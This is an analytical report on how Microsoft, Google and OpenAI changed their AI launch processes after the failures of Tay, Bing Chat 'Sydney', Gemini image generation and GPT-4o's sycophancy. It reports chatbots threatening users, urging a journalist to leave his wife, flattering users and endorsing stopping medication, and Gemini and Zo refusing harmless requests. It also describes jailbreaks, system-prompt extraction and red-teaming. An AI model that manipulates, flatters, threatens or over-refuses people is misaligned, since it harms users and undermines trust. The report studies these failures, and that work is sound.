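Microsoft released a successor, Zo, in December 2016. Zo refused to discuss subjects such as politics and religion, and changed the subject even when a user mentioned them innocently. Microsoft very probably added this restriction because of Tay, since it closely matches what went wrong there. The fix was crude and didn't always work, as Zo still told a reporter in 2017 that the Quran was very violent. The restriction ended when Microsoft retired Zo in 2019.

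Microsoft also developed rules for AI across the company. In 2017 it formed Aether, a committee of researchers and engineers who advise its leaders on AI. The company adopted a set of AI principles in 2018 and created an Office of Responsible AI in 2019 to write internal rules. Those rules make up the Responsible AI Standard, which turns the principles into requirements for product teams. Microsoft published the second version in June 2022, eight months before it launched Bing Chat.

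Tay may have led to these changes. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has said that it greatly influenced the company's approach to AI. In a February 2023 statement to Matsakis (2023), reported in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, a spokesperson also credited "past learnings" with shaping that approach, particularly the company's AI principles. But the statement did not name Tay, and Microsoft made it while answering questions about another embarrassing chatbot, when it had a strong incentive to present past failures as lessons.

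The content of the principles is also weak evidence that Tay led to them. The principles are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency and accountability. A company that had never launched Tay could easily have adopted the same list, and several did at about that time. Microsoft also faced criticism in 2018 because its face-analysis software had higher error rates for darker-skinned women, a problem at least as relevant to fairness as Tay. Tay probably helped the people inside Microsoft who wanted rules, but the evidence that it led to the principles is mostly Microsoft's own account.

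Microsoft and OpenAI also had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was to review powerful new models before release. Microsoft says the board's processes date to 2021 and that the companies used them for GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind Bing Chat.

### What Microsoft tested before Bing Chat

Microsoft's thorough preparation for Bing Chat suggests that it had not forgotten Tay. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes work that started in late summer 2022, when staff from Microsoft and OpenAI deliberately provoked GPT-4 into harmful answers without extra safeguards. Further teams then attacked the Bing product itself. Engineers added classifiers, which are models that flag harmful text in a user's message or in the reply. Microsoft also admitted users gradually from a waiting list and made them sign in.

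It also automated some of the testing:

1. Experts wrote templates for conversations that could lead to harmful content.
2. A second chatbot played the user and held those conversations with Bing.
3. GPT-4 labelled the results, using guidelines that the team refined until its labels largely agreed with those of human reviewers.
4. The labels produced a score for how well Bing avoided harmful content, which the team could measure again whenever the product changed.

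Much of this responds directly to Tay's failure. Anonymous crowds could talk to Tay on its first day, whereas Bing Chat's users had accounts that Microsoft could block. A hostile group also could not retrain Bing Chat for everyone else by talking to it.

But a score like this covers only conversations that someone thought to write a template for. Microsoft says it measured harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) and claims that the search results didn't support. A chatbot that gradually turns possessive or spiteful doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, though its worst threats might have counted as harmful content.

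### How long conversations went wrong

A two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* journalist, made Bing Chat notorious. In it, the chatbot used its internal codename, Sydney. After Roose prodded it about its hidden wishes, it told him that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. It also threatened other users after they published its confidential instructions.

With each user message, the system also sent the model the recent conversation, the search results and Microsoft's standing instructions. In a short chat, the instructions and search results made up most of the model's input. As the chat got longer, a larger share came from the user and from the model's own earlier replies. If those replies had become emotional, the most natural continuation was another emotional reply.

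Microsoft gave a similar explanation a week after launch. In *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, the Bing team reported that chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that it sometimes mirrored the user's tone. The team said that this took a lot of prompting and that most people would never see it. It also admitted that it hadn't fully envisioned people using the chat for social entertainment.

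Both chatbots took on the character of what people typed to them. Tay repeated to the public the abuse it had picked up from hostile users, while the effect on Bing Chat stayed within one conversation and could occur without an attack. Whether Bing Chat counts as a recurrence depends on how broadly we describe the fault. Microsoft had fixed the narrower fault, that strangers could teach its chatbot abuse, but not the broader one, that the chatbot drifted towards whatever it had been reading.

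According to the same post, 71% of users had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs-up. Such ratings are a fair measure of a search engine, but they were nearly useless for detecting this fault because most people asked a few questions and left. OpenAI had much the same problem with its A/B test two years later.

### The warnings from India

Within days, the Bing team wrote in Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions* that internal testing would not typically uncover chats this long and intricate. This explanation has some merit. If one conversation in 10,000 goes badly wrong, a team that tries 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing a failure, while a million public conversations would produce about 100.

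Besides testing internally, Microsoft had been trying out a chat feature called Sydney on the public in India since late 2020, at first with older models. On 23 November 2022, about eleven weeks before the launch, a user wrote on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot had called her "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic but noted that they closely resembled the ones that later made headlines. According to Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, the bot also told the user that it did not need or respect her feedback.

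Another user wrote that Microsoft should fix the bot completely or remove it. The customer service representative who answered on the forum didn't seem to know which product they meant. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, said in February 2023 that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that his team had missed some cases.

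The trial produced the evidence, but nobody took it to the people who could delay the launch. More red teaming would not have solved that. Microsoft needed someone to read the forum and recognise the complaint as a safety problem, and that person needed the authority to delay the launch.

The trial had also started without the required review by the Deployment Safety Board. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Roose (2024) that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop the wider rollout after learning of the tests through reports of strange behaviour. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it confirmed that Bing had run a small test that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4. It said the board had not reviewed the test beforehand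 but had approved it later.

It isn't clear whether the November complaint came from that version or an older one. Either way, the bypass matters because approval given after a test has started can't stop it from starting. In May 2026, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in court that launching the tests without initial approval indicated that OpenAI was not upholding its safety processes, according to Courthouse News.

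The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI warned Microsoft against releasing a chatbot based on the unfinished model too early. If the report is right, Microsoft had a warning from its supplier as well as from its users.

### Five turns, then thirty

Microsoft kept Bing Chat running but capped the length of conversations on 17 February 2023, ten days after the launch. The limit was five turns a session and 50 a day, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, where a turn is one question and one reply. After five turns the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier conversation from the model's input. The team reasoned that five turns were enough for most users to find their answer.

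Microsoft's five-question limit was a well-aimed fix. If the trouble began at about 15 questions, the limit would prevent most of it, even if nobody fully understood why the model behaved as it did. But it also took away something people liked, and users complained. Microsoft began to loosen the limit within days.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, 7 February | No limit | No limit |
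| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| March | 15 | 150 |
| 25 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

The last three rows draw on Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) and Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023). By 25 March, 36 days after the first cap, Microsoft allowed conversations longer than the length at which it had found the problem, and by June it allowed twice that length.

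The increases in the chat limit could be a lapse or a sensible retreat from an emergency measure. The Bing team had said from the start that it meant to restore longer chats responsibly. In early March Microsoft added a counter showing how many turns remained and a setting that let users choose between precise and creative replies. It was also changing the product daily. There is no published test showing that, say, a 25-turn conversation in June was less likely to go wrong than one in February. No wave of Sydney stories followed the increases, which suggests that some other fix was working, although by then a strange reply from Bing was also less newsworthy.

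### The end of the ethics and society team

On 6 March 2023, 17 days after the first cap, Microsoft told the remaining members of its ethics and society team that it was eliminating the team. The team had helped product designers apply the company's principles. It had about 30 people at its peak in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers, and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*.

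Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting that followed the reorganisation. John Montgomery, a vice president, told the team that Nadella and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, were pressing staff very hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. When one employee asked him to reconsider, he declined and said the work was moving into individual product teams rather than disappearing.

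A great deal of money was behind that pressure. Microsoft had told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would be worth $2 billion a year in revenue. The episode looks much like the cycle that Haunschild and colleagues described in drug companies, where attention drifts back from safety to new products. Microsoft made the main cut to one of its safety teams in October, while it was preparing its riskiest chatbot since Tay. That was before the November complaint and four months before the launch, so the cut wasn't a reaction to Sydney.

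Microsoft replied that over six years it had increased the number of people in its product teams and its Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for applying the principles. It gave Platformer no figures, and its wording could include a product manager who was given one extra duty. Still, the reply may well be true, since the Office of Responsible AI survived and two other groups worked on the subject.

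The employees said the groups did different jobs. One former employee said that people would look at the office's principles and not know how they applied, and that the ethics and society team existed to show them. For instance, the team warned in a memo that Bing's image generator could copy living artists' styles, and proposed blocking prompts that named them. Employees said Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking those prompts. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns.

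A larger total headcount wouldn't settle this disagreement. NASA also had a safety office between Challenger and Columbia, but the office lacked the independence to insist on its safety concerns.

### The launch process since Sydney

Microsoft later renamed Bing Chat as Copilot. In February 2024, a year after Sydney, users posted new hostile replies from the chatbot, including one telling a person who had mentioned post-traumatic stress that it didn't care whether they lived or died. Microsoft attributed the replies to prompts deliberately written to get past its safety systems, and said it had strengthened its filters. It had explained Tay in much the same way. The explanation may be accurate, but Lee had promised eight years earlier to anticipate malicious intent better, so Microsoft should have prepared for such prompts, and they don't excuse the failure.

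In May 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a feature that would take frequent snapshots of a user's screen and make them searchable. Security researchers showed that malicious software could read the stored data. Microsoft then made the feature optional, added encryption and postponed the launch days before the planned date. It did not release Recall generally until April 2025. The delay came before the public had the product, which was better than what happened with Tay or Bing Chat. But outsiders prompted it, and Microsoft's own reviewers had either missed the weakness or accepted it.

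Microsoft published its first annual transparency report on responsible AI in the same month it announced Recall (Hutson and Crampton, 2025, *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*). The company had promised such reports to the White House in July 2023, so they were partly a response to political pressure as well as to Sydney. It published the third on 1 September 2026.

Two additions in Microsoft's third report, the *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), bear directly on the old failures. One is a set of policies for managing risk in "sensitive human-AI interactions", which sounds like the category that was missing in 2023. The other is an alliance with 18 universities to attack Microsoft's systems from outside. Microsoft still describes a central process that checks, before release, whether teams have dealt with the risks.

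Microsoft has also reorganised its Responsible AI Standard around models, platform services and applications, according to *Microsoft tightens AI governance as agentic risks rise* (Lagonsin, 2026). That division would have been useful for Bing Chat, where OpenAI built the model, Microsoft built the application, and the fault appeared when people used the two together at length.

### How the changes score

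| Change | Announced | Put into use | In use a year later | Worked at the next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of Tay | Yes | Yes, after one accidental return | Yes | Did not apply to Bing Chat |
| Zo's blocked topics | Unclear | Yes | Yes, until Zo ended in 2019 | Partly |
| Responsible AI Standard and central review | Yes | Yes | Yes, and still in use in 2026 | No for Bing Chat, partly for Recall |
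| Joint Deployment Safety Board | Yes | Yes | Yes, but Microsoft bypassed it in India | No |
| Limits on conversation length | Yes | Yes | Unclear, and six times looser by June 2023 | Probably, while they were tight |
| Annual transparency reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

Of these changes, the Standard has lasted longest, through a change of technology and the loss of a team that helped people use it. It also has the weakest documented link to Tay. The fixes that most closely fit a particular failure, Zo's topic list and the cap on turns, were temporary or ended with the product.

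The last column probably makes Microsoft's central review look worse than it is. When reviewers stop a bad launch early, there is no failure to report, so the public mostly sees the cases they missed. The most useful addition to Microsoft's annual report would be a list of the launches its reviewers delayed, with the reasons for each delay and who first raised the problem.

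## What did Google change after its photo-labelling and Gemini image failures?

In 2015, Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas. Google blocked the label, and the block was still in place almost eight years later. In 2024, its Gemini chatbot drew Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers. Google then promised to change how it launches AI products, but that change is much harder to check than a blocked label.

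### The missing gorillas

Google released Photos as a stand-alone app in May 2015. The app labelled the people, places and things in users' pictures to make the pictures searchable. That June, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that the app had tagged him and a friend, both Black, as gorillas. Google apologised and soon stopped the app from identifying gorillas at all.

An image-recognition model typically scores a picture against each label it has learned, and the app shows the labels with high scores. To repair the fault, engineers would have to retrain the model until it stopped confusing Black people with gorillas. Blocking the label is a workaround, because the model may still make the mistake but users never see it. A repaired app would label gorillas in zoo photos without ever applying that label to a person.

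By that standard, Google had not repaired Photos in 2018 or in 2023. Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) reported that the app still couldn't find gorillas. For The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023), reporters searched 44 pictures that included gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans and monkeys. The app found none of these, though it did find cats and kangaroos. The AI Incident Database files both articles under the 2015 incident, which makes this fix easier to follow than most.

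PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) reports that Google kept the block in 2023 because it judged that the benefit of the label did not outweigh the risk of harm. Some arithmetic supports this. Suppose a much better model made the mistake once in ten million pictures of people. If the app handled a billion such pictures a day, it would still make this insulting mistake about 100 times a day, and users would gain only the ability to search for primates. Keeping the block is defensible, but it also means Google never has to show whether the underlying model has improved.

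Apple's photo app had the same gap in 2023, although the scandal had been over Google's. The New York Times attributed this to both companies' fear of repeating the mistake. If so, the lesson spread to a competitor, as lessons from mining disasters did, but Apple adopted the workaround rather than a fix.

Blocking primate terms also does not prevent similar errors with other words. In PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025), the photographer William Damien wrote that a search for "dog" on his iPhone returned a portrait of his late grandmother, who was Black. This was a single picture in one person's library, and he suspected that his high-contrast black-and-white editing had confused the software.

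The New York Times test appears to be the latest controlled check of Google Photos. Google has since added Ask Photos, a search feature that uses Gemini. In June 2026, ARY News' *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* relayed complaints that the feature struggled to find a monkey at the zoo. The cause could be the old block or just poor search. Two months later, Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) described one user's report that searches for "cannabis" and "marijuana" returned nothing, even with Gemini switched off, while "hemp" worked. If the user was right, Google still blocks some words when people search their own photos. Neither report shows whether "gorilla" is still blocked.

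### How Gemini produced false history

Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024, using the Imagen 2 model. About three weeks later, users on X were sharing pictures of a Black woman as an American founding father and of Nazi-era soldiers who were Black or Asian. Some accused the tool of bias against white people. TRT World's *Google apologises for racially insensitive AI images* noted that the Associated Press could not verify which prompts had produced the pictures. But Google acknowledged the fault and stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

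Google had been trying to avoid an older problem, which is that image generators tend to show lighter-skinned men unless corrected, because some groups are over-represented in the pictures they learn from. Google's researchers had warned of such biases in a 2022 paper on the first Imagen and cited them as one reason for not releasing a public demo. Competition from ChatGPT then increased the pressure on Google to release products.

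The day after the pause, Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president who ran Google's search engine, explained what had happened. According to Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. Two things then went wrong:

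- The tuning did not allow for prompts that should clearly not produce a range. A request for a German soldier of 1943 doesn't mention ethnicity any more than a request for a football player does, but the history largely determines it. Gemini seems to have treated both prompts as leaving the choice open.
- The model became much more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless prompts because it wrongly treated them as sensitive. Raghavan said that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get one.

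Raghavan did not say whether the tuning changed the model itself or added hidden words to users' prompts. The difference could affect how long a fix lasts, because engineers can quickly delete hidden words, but a tendency that comes from training may return with the next model.

The past problems Raghavan listed were violent images, sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. He did not mention the gorilla scandal, so his account is not evidence that it led Google to overcorrect nine years later.

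### What Pichai promised

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff a few days later that the responses were unacceptable. In a note reviewed by NPR and reported by Michigan Public (2024), he promised structural changes, updated product guidelines, improved launch processes, and robust evaluations and red-teaming. He also mentioned unspecified "technical recommendations". The longer text on 9to5Google adds only that Google was reviewing all of this and would make the necessary changes. He gave no dates and did not specify what product teams could no longer launch.

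In April 2024, Pichai told staff in *Building for our AI future* that Google was moving the Responsible AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind, which builds its models. Google had recently moved other responsibility teams into a central Trust and Safety group. It was also standardising launch requirements for AI features and spending more on red-teaming and evaluations, partly so that responses would be accurate and match what users had asked for, an aim that closely fits the Gemini failure.

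The staff moves are harder to attribute to the failure. Pichai presented them alongside mergers of hardware and research teams, as part of a year-long effort to simplify the company and speed up its work. Safety staff who work alongside the model's builders can raise problems earlier, but they may find it harder to oppose a launch that their own division wants. NASA's safety staff had a similar difficulty when they depended on the shuttle programme for funding.

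In October 2024, Google also moved the Gemini app team into Google DeepMind. Google said in *The AI opportunity* that the reasons included better feedback and faster deployment of new models. The move could help Google correct models quickly after complaints, which would be valuable, but a change meant partly to speed up deployment is weak evidence that launches became more careful.

### People return with limits

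Google began letting Gemini generate images of people again in late August 2024, six months after the pause, with a new model called Imagen 3. Paying subscribers to Gemini's Advanced, Business and Enterprise plans got an early version first, in English only. Google said in *New in Gemini* that it would not support photorealistic images of identifiable people, depictions of minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes.

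These limits do little to prevent historical inaccuracy. A ban on images of identifiable people prevents some deepfakes, but it wouldn't stop Gemini from generating an anonymous soldier of a historically wrong ethnicity. Google also mentioned technical improvements, better evaluation sets, red-teaming and product principles, which could prevent such errors. The gradual release helped too, because fewer people would see a fault before Google could correct it.

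Raghavan had promised extensive testing before the feature came back, and Google said it had done some testing. But it gave no scores in the announcement, so readers could not tell how much more accurate the new version was, or on which prompts.

Checking whether Google has repaired the fault would take at least three sets of prompts. Testers would first ask for a person without describing them, as in "a doctor", and count who appears over many attempts. They would then specify the person's ethnicity and count refusals and wrong answers. Finally, they would ask for historical scenes and compare the pictures with the historical record. A model would have to do well on all three at once, because Google could easily improve the historical pictures by weakening the tuning for variety, and the doctors might then all be light-skinned men. Someone would have to repeat the check whenever Google replaced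 the model.

### AI Overviews, three months later

The first big test of the promised launch process came in May 2024, when Google released AI Overviews, AI-written answers above the search results, to everyone in the United States. In his February apology, Raghavan had recommended Google Search for reliable information on current topics, but an AI Overview in Search suggested using glue to keep cheese on a pizza.

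Google defended its preparation in *AI Overviews*, a blog post published about two weeks after the launch. It said it had red-teamed the feature, evaluated it on samples of typical queries and tried it on a share of real search traffic. It also said many of the worst screenshots were fake, including those of answers about smoking while pregnant.

The real errors occurred because a language model wrote each answer from web pages that Google's ranking systems had found, so it could accurately repeat what a bad source said. Almost nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat, and hardly any pages discussed the question. One that did was a satirical article republished by a geological software company, and the model presented its joke as fact. Similar errors, including the pizza advice, came from sarcastic posts on discussion forums.

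A sample of typical queries would miss such a question almost by definition, much as Microsoft's testing missed Bing Chat's long conversations. Red-teaming should have caught it, since a large part of a red team's job is to think of odd questions.

Google reported more than a dozen technical improvements. It got better at detecting nonsensical questions that shouldn't have an overview, restricted satire and advice from user-generated content, and showed fewer overviews for some kinds of queries, including some about health. These changes are better aimed than a block on one word because they apply to whole groups of questions, including new ones. But several of them, like the gorilla fix, reduce errors by giving no answer.

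The company also said it had found policy violations on fewer than one in seven million of the unique queries that produced an overview. That figure counts harmful or obscene content but not answers that are merely wrong. Google said only that overviews were about as accurate as its older featured snippets (short extracts from web pages), and didn't give an accuracy rate.

AI Overviews did not repeat the Gemini image fault, but their failure is still evidence against Google's launch process, because Pichai had promised thorough checks before release. The timing partly excuses Google, since Pichai said in April that the launch requirements were still being worked on, and a feature due in May may have been too far along to benefit from them.

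### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In late March 2025, a year after Pichai's promises, Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing its safety results. Google said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but launched it without a model card, Google's version of a system card.

*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) pointed out that Google had promised the White House in July 2023 to publish such reports for major releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. Google had made related promises under a G7 code that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. On 2 April, a Google spokesperson said the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

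Google published the six-page model card on 16 April, three weeks after releasing the model. It told Kahn and Nolan (*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, 2025) that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". Google said in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that it would publish a detailed technical report once per model family, after making the family generally available. A longer report followed in late June.

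Much of the dispute is about what counts as a release. Google called the model a "preview", and *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) reported that Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. But people outside the company could already use this model, and Google was offering it widely to American college students. A model's risks depend on what it can do and who can use it, not on whether it is called a preview. Letting a company delay its report by choosing a label leaves a large loophole.

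Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suggested that Google might not have finished its safety tests before the launch. He said it might also have finished them and adopted a new policy of withholding the results. The second explanation fits Google's statements better, but for weeks outsiders could not tell which was right.

In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust in a letter that the campaign group PauseAI (2025) published. They asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, commit to a timetable for its reports and name its outside testers. The company replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its testers included the UK's AI Security Institute (Nolan, 2025). In April, it had not answered Fortune's question about whether the institute had tested the model.

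Google did not make a regular practice of giving that answer. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, complained that Google's model card for the later Gemini 3 did not name the outside testers.

Other AI companies' safety reporting was also late or incomplete. OpenAI had published the system card for its Deep Research product weeks late and declined to publish one for GPT-4.1, and critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 similarly thin. Competitive pressure and a less demanding US government probably explain more of this pattern than anything particular to Google.

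The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro is limited evidence of whether Google kept Pichai's promises. He had promised better checks before launch, and the pledges to report results were made separately. Google could have run every new check on the model and still published the results late.

### The defects and the launch process

| Change | Announced | Put into use | In use a year later | Worked at the next test |
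|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block on the gorilla label | Yes | Yes | Yes, and still in use in May 2023 | Yes, for the blocked words only |
| Pause on images of people | Yes | Yes | No, Google lifted it after six months | Depends on the version that replaced it |
| Improved images of people | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Moves of responsibility teams | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Standard launch requirements | Yes | Under way in April 2024 | Unclear | No for AI Overviews, if they applied |
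| More evaluations and red-teaming | Yes | Yes, by Google's account | Yes, by Google's account | No for AI Overviews |

The block scores best of the changes in the table and is also the least ambitious. It required no judgement at later launches and almost no resources to maintain.

Most of the evidence about Google's launch process comes from Google itself. Its spokesperson described pre-release evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the AI Agent Index, a survey of what developers disclose about their AI agents, records Google's statement that staff and outside raters red-team the Gemini app. So the testing probably continued, but it is unclear whether it could stop a launch. The newsletter Transformer relayed a 2025 Wired report that some of Google's reviewers had quit over concerns about launches, and that the company had added trust and safety roles. Google could have added staff and still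 frustrated its reviewers if they could object to launches but not delay them.

Anyone with a picture of a gorilla can quickly check whether Google Photos still blocks the label. But Pichai never made the launch requirements public, so when AI Overviews recommended putting glue on pizza, outsiders couldn't tell whether a team had skipped a check or passed one that was too easy.

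## Have OpenAI's changes after the GPT-4o sycophancy rollback held?

OpenAI disclosed far more about its plans after the April 2025 flattery episode than Google did after the Gemini pictures. It named six changes to how it tests, approves and announces ChatGPT updates, and several of them should be visible in system cards and release notes. By late 2026, OpenAI's tests had clearly improved, but it is much harder to say whether anyone at the company would now stop the launch of a flattering model.

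### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon shared screenshots of ChatGPT praising whatever they wrote. One said on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see that the model wasn't behaving as expected, and they edited the system prompt late that night. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

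A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt from before and after the edit. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the old text told the model to match the user's "vibe" and the new text told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". If the texts are genuine, the old instruction probably made the problem worse, but OpenAI's postmortem of 2 May attributed the problem mostly to training.

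Changes that each looked beneficial alone could still do harm together. Suppose a flattering answer loses three points on the main reward signal. Rewarding thumbs-up clicks adds two points, and a second change happens to add two more. Either change alone would leave the answer one point down, so training would still discourage flattery, but both together would put it one point up, and training would encourage it.

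OpenAI's reviewers had little chance of catching the sycophancy because the company had no launch test for it and hadn't asked its hands-on testers to look for it. Some of those testers were more worried about changes in the model's tone and style. Testers who had doubts could offer only their impressions against a successful A/B test.

Later research suggests that the A/B test was misleading. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reports that the 2,400 participants in a Stanford study, published in *Science* in March 2026, preferred flattering answers and came away more convinced that they were right. If ChatGPT's users share that preference, a test that counts approval will tend to favour the more flattering of two models.

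### The six pledges

In the table, "kept" means that there is public evidence that OpenAI did what it promised. It doesn't mean that the change worked.

| Pledge of 2 May 2025 | Grade in late 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Let behaviour problems block a launch, even on qualitative signs | Cannot be checked | OpenAI launched several models with worse safety scores than their predecessors |
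| Test for sycophancy before launch | Kept in August 2025, cannot be checked since | Scores for GPT-5, none in several later cards |
| Add an opt-in "alpha" phase in some cases | Partly kept | Early-access partners tried GPT-5.5 |
| Give hands-on testing more weight | Cannot be checked | OpenAI doesn't publish how it weighs testers' views |
| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | Kept | New tests in October 2025 and March 2026 |
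| Announce even subtle updates and explain known limitations | Mostly kept | Release notes for small changes of style |

### A sycophancy score appears, then disappears

OpenAI had a sycophancy test ready for its next major model, GPT-5, which it released on 7 August 2025. Its staff had each model respond to conversations that resembled real use, then scored the responses, with lower scores being better. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores of 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o, 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model, and 0.040 for its slower reasoning model. In early A/B tests, the fast model's answers were sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o's for free users and 75% less often for paying users.

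The A/B figures are more convincing because they come from a random sample of ChatGPT's answers to real users. But OpenAI published only the relative fall. A drop from 10% of answers to 3% and a drop from 1% to 0.3% are both 70% reductions, but with hundreds of millions of users they would leave very different numbers of sycophantic answers.

The card also leaves out the most useful comparison, the score of the version OpenAI withdrew in April. Its baseline was the GPT-4o in use that summer. Without the withdrawn version's score, readers can't tell whether the new test would have caught the failure that prompted it.

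OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. This was a deeper repair than the April edit to the system prompt because, as OpenAI acknowledged, system prompts have a more limited effect on a model's answers. But a model trained this way may learn to avoid only the flattery that the scoring procedure can detect. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that a developer might end up teaching the model "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". *GPT-5s Are Alive*, an online essay on the new model, similarly argues that subtler flattery was a large improvement on GPT-4o's behavior but is harder for users to notice.

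OpenAI then stopped including the score in the system cards for ChatGPT's everyday models. The score does not appear in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published that November, *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), or the August update to its next model, *GPT-5.6* (2026).

OpenAI may still run the test without publishing the result, which would clearly keep its pledge. It may instead have merged the test into another one, or dropped it because the scores had become too low to be informative, neither of which would clearly keep the pledge. The omission is hard to excuse, because publishing the score would take one row in a table that OpenAI already produces for each launch.

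### New tests for emotional reliance

The evidence is strongest for the pledge to improve evaluations. In October 2025, OpenAI introduced tests for emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT) and for conversations in which a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The company estimated that 0.15% of users showed heightened attachment in a given week, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. That would be about 1.2 million of its roughly 800 million weekly users.

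OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the updated model with the August version. The share of answers that stayed within OpenAI's policy rose from 50.7% to 97.6% on emotional reliance and from 27.3% to 92.6% on mental health.

These gains look larger than they were because OpenAI had built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Still, the old version was GPT-5, which OpenAI had presented in August as much less sycophantic. A model could evidently do well on the sycophancy test and still encourage attachment in about half of a set of difficult conversations.

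OpenAI then promised in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* to make both subjects part of its standard safety testing, and it did. For GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it replaced the fixed test conversations with ones in which a simulated user adapts to the model's replies and tries to draw it into bad behaviour. The score counts every reply instead of only the last. This method is suited to catching faults that build up over a long chat, as Bing Chat's did.

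The company also tests whether its models follow its Model Spec, the public document that describes how they should behave. According to OpenAI's alignment blog, a GPT-5 model scores each answer from 1 to 7 five times, and the median score determines whether the answer complies. An AI grader may share some blind spots with the model it is grading, but even a weak test of this kind is better than what OpenAI had in April 2025. The Spec already opposed sycophancy by then, but no launch test enforced that rule. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown-up mode*, written before GPT-4.5 came out, quotes the Spec's aim that models should act like "a firm sounding board".

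None of these tests replaces the missing sycophancy score, because a model can call a terrible business plan brilliant without encouraging emotional dependence or mishandling a mental health crisis.

### Launching with worse scores

The new tests let outsiders partly check whether OpenAI is keeping its most important pledge, that behaviour problems can block a launch. Since October 2025, new models have tended to do slightly worse on emotional reliance than the ones they replaced.

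| New model | Type of test | Previous model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, October 2025 | Fixed conversations | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Simulated conversations | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| GPT-Live-1 (voice), July 2026 | Voice prompts | 88% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Simulated conversations | 98.9% | 96.1% |

The percentages are the share of answers that stayed within policy. Only the two rows for simulated conversations can be compared with each other. The voice scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-Live* card. GPT-5.1 also did slightly worse in November 2025.

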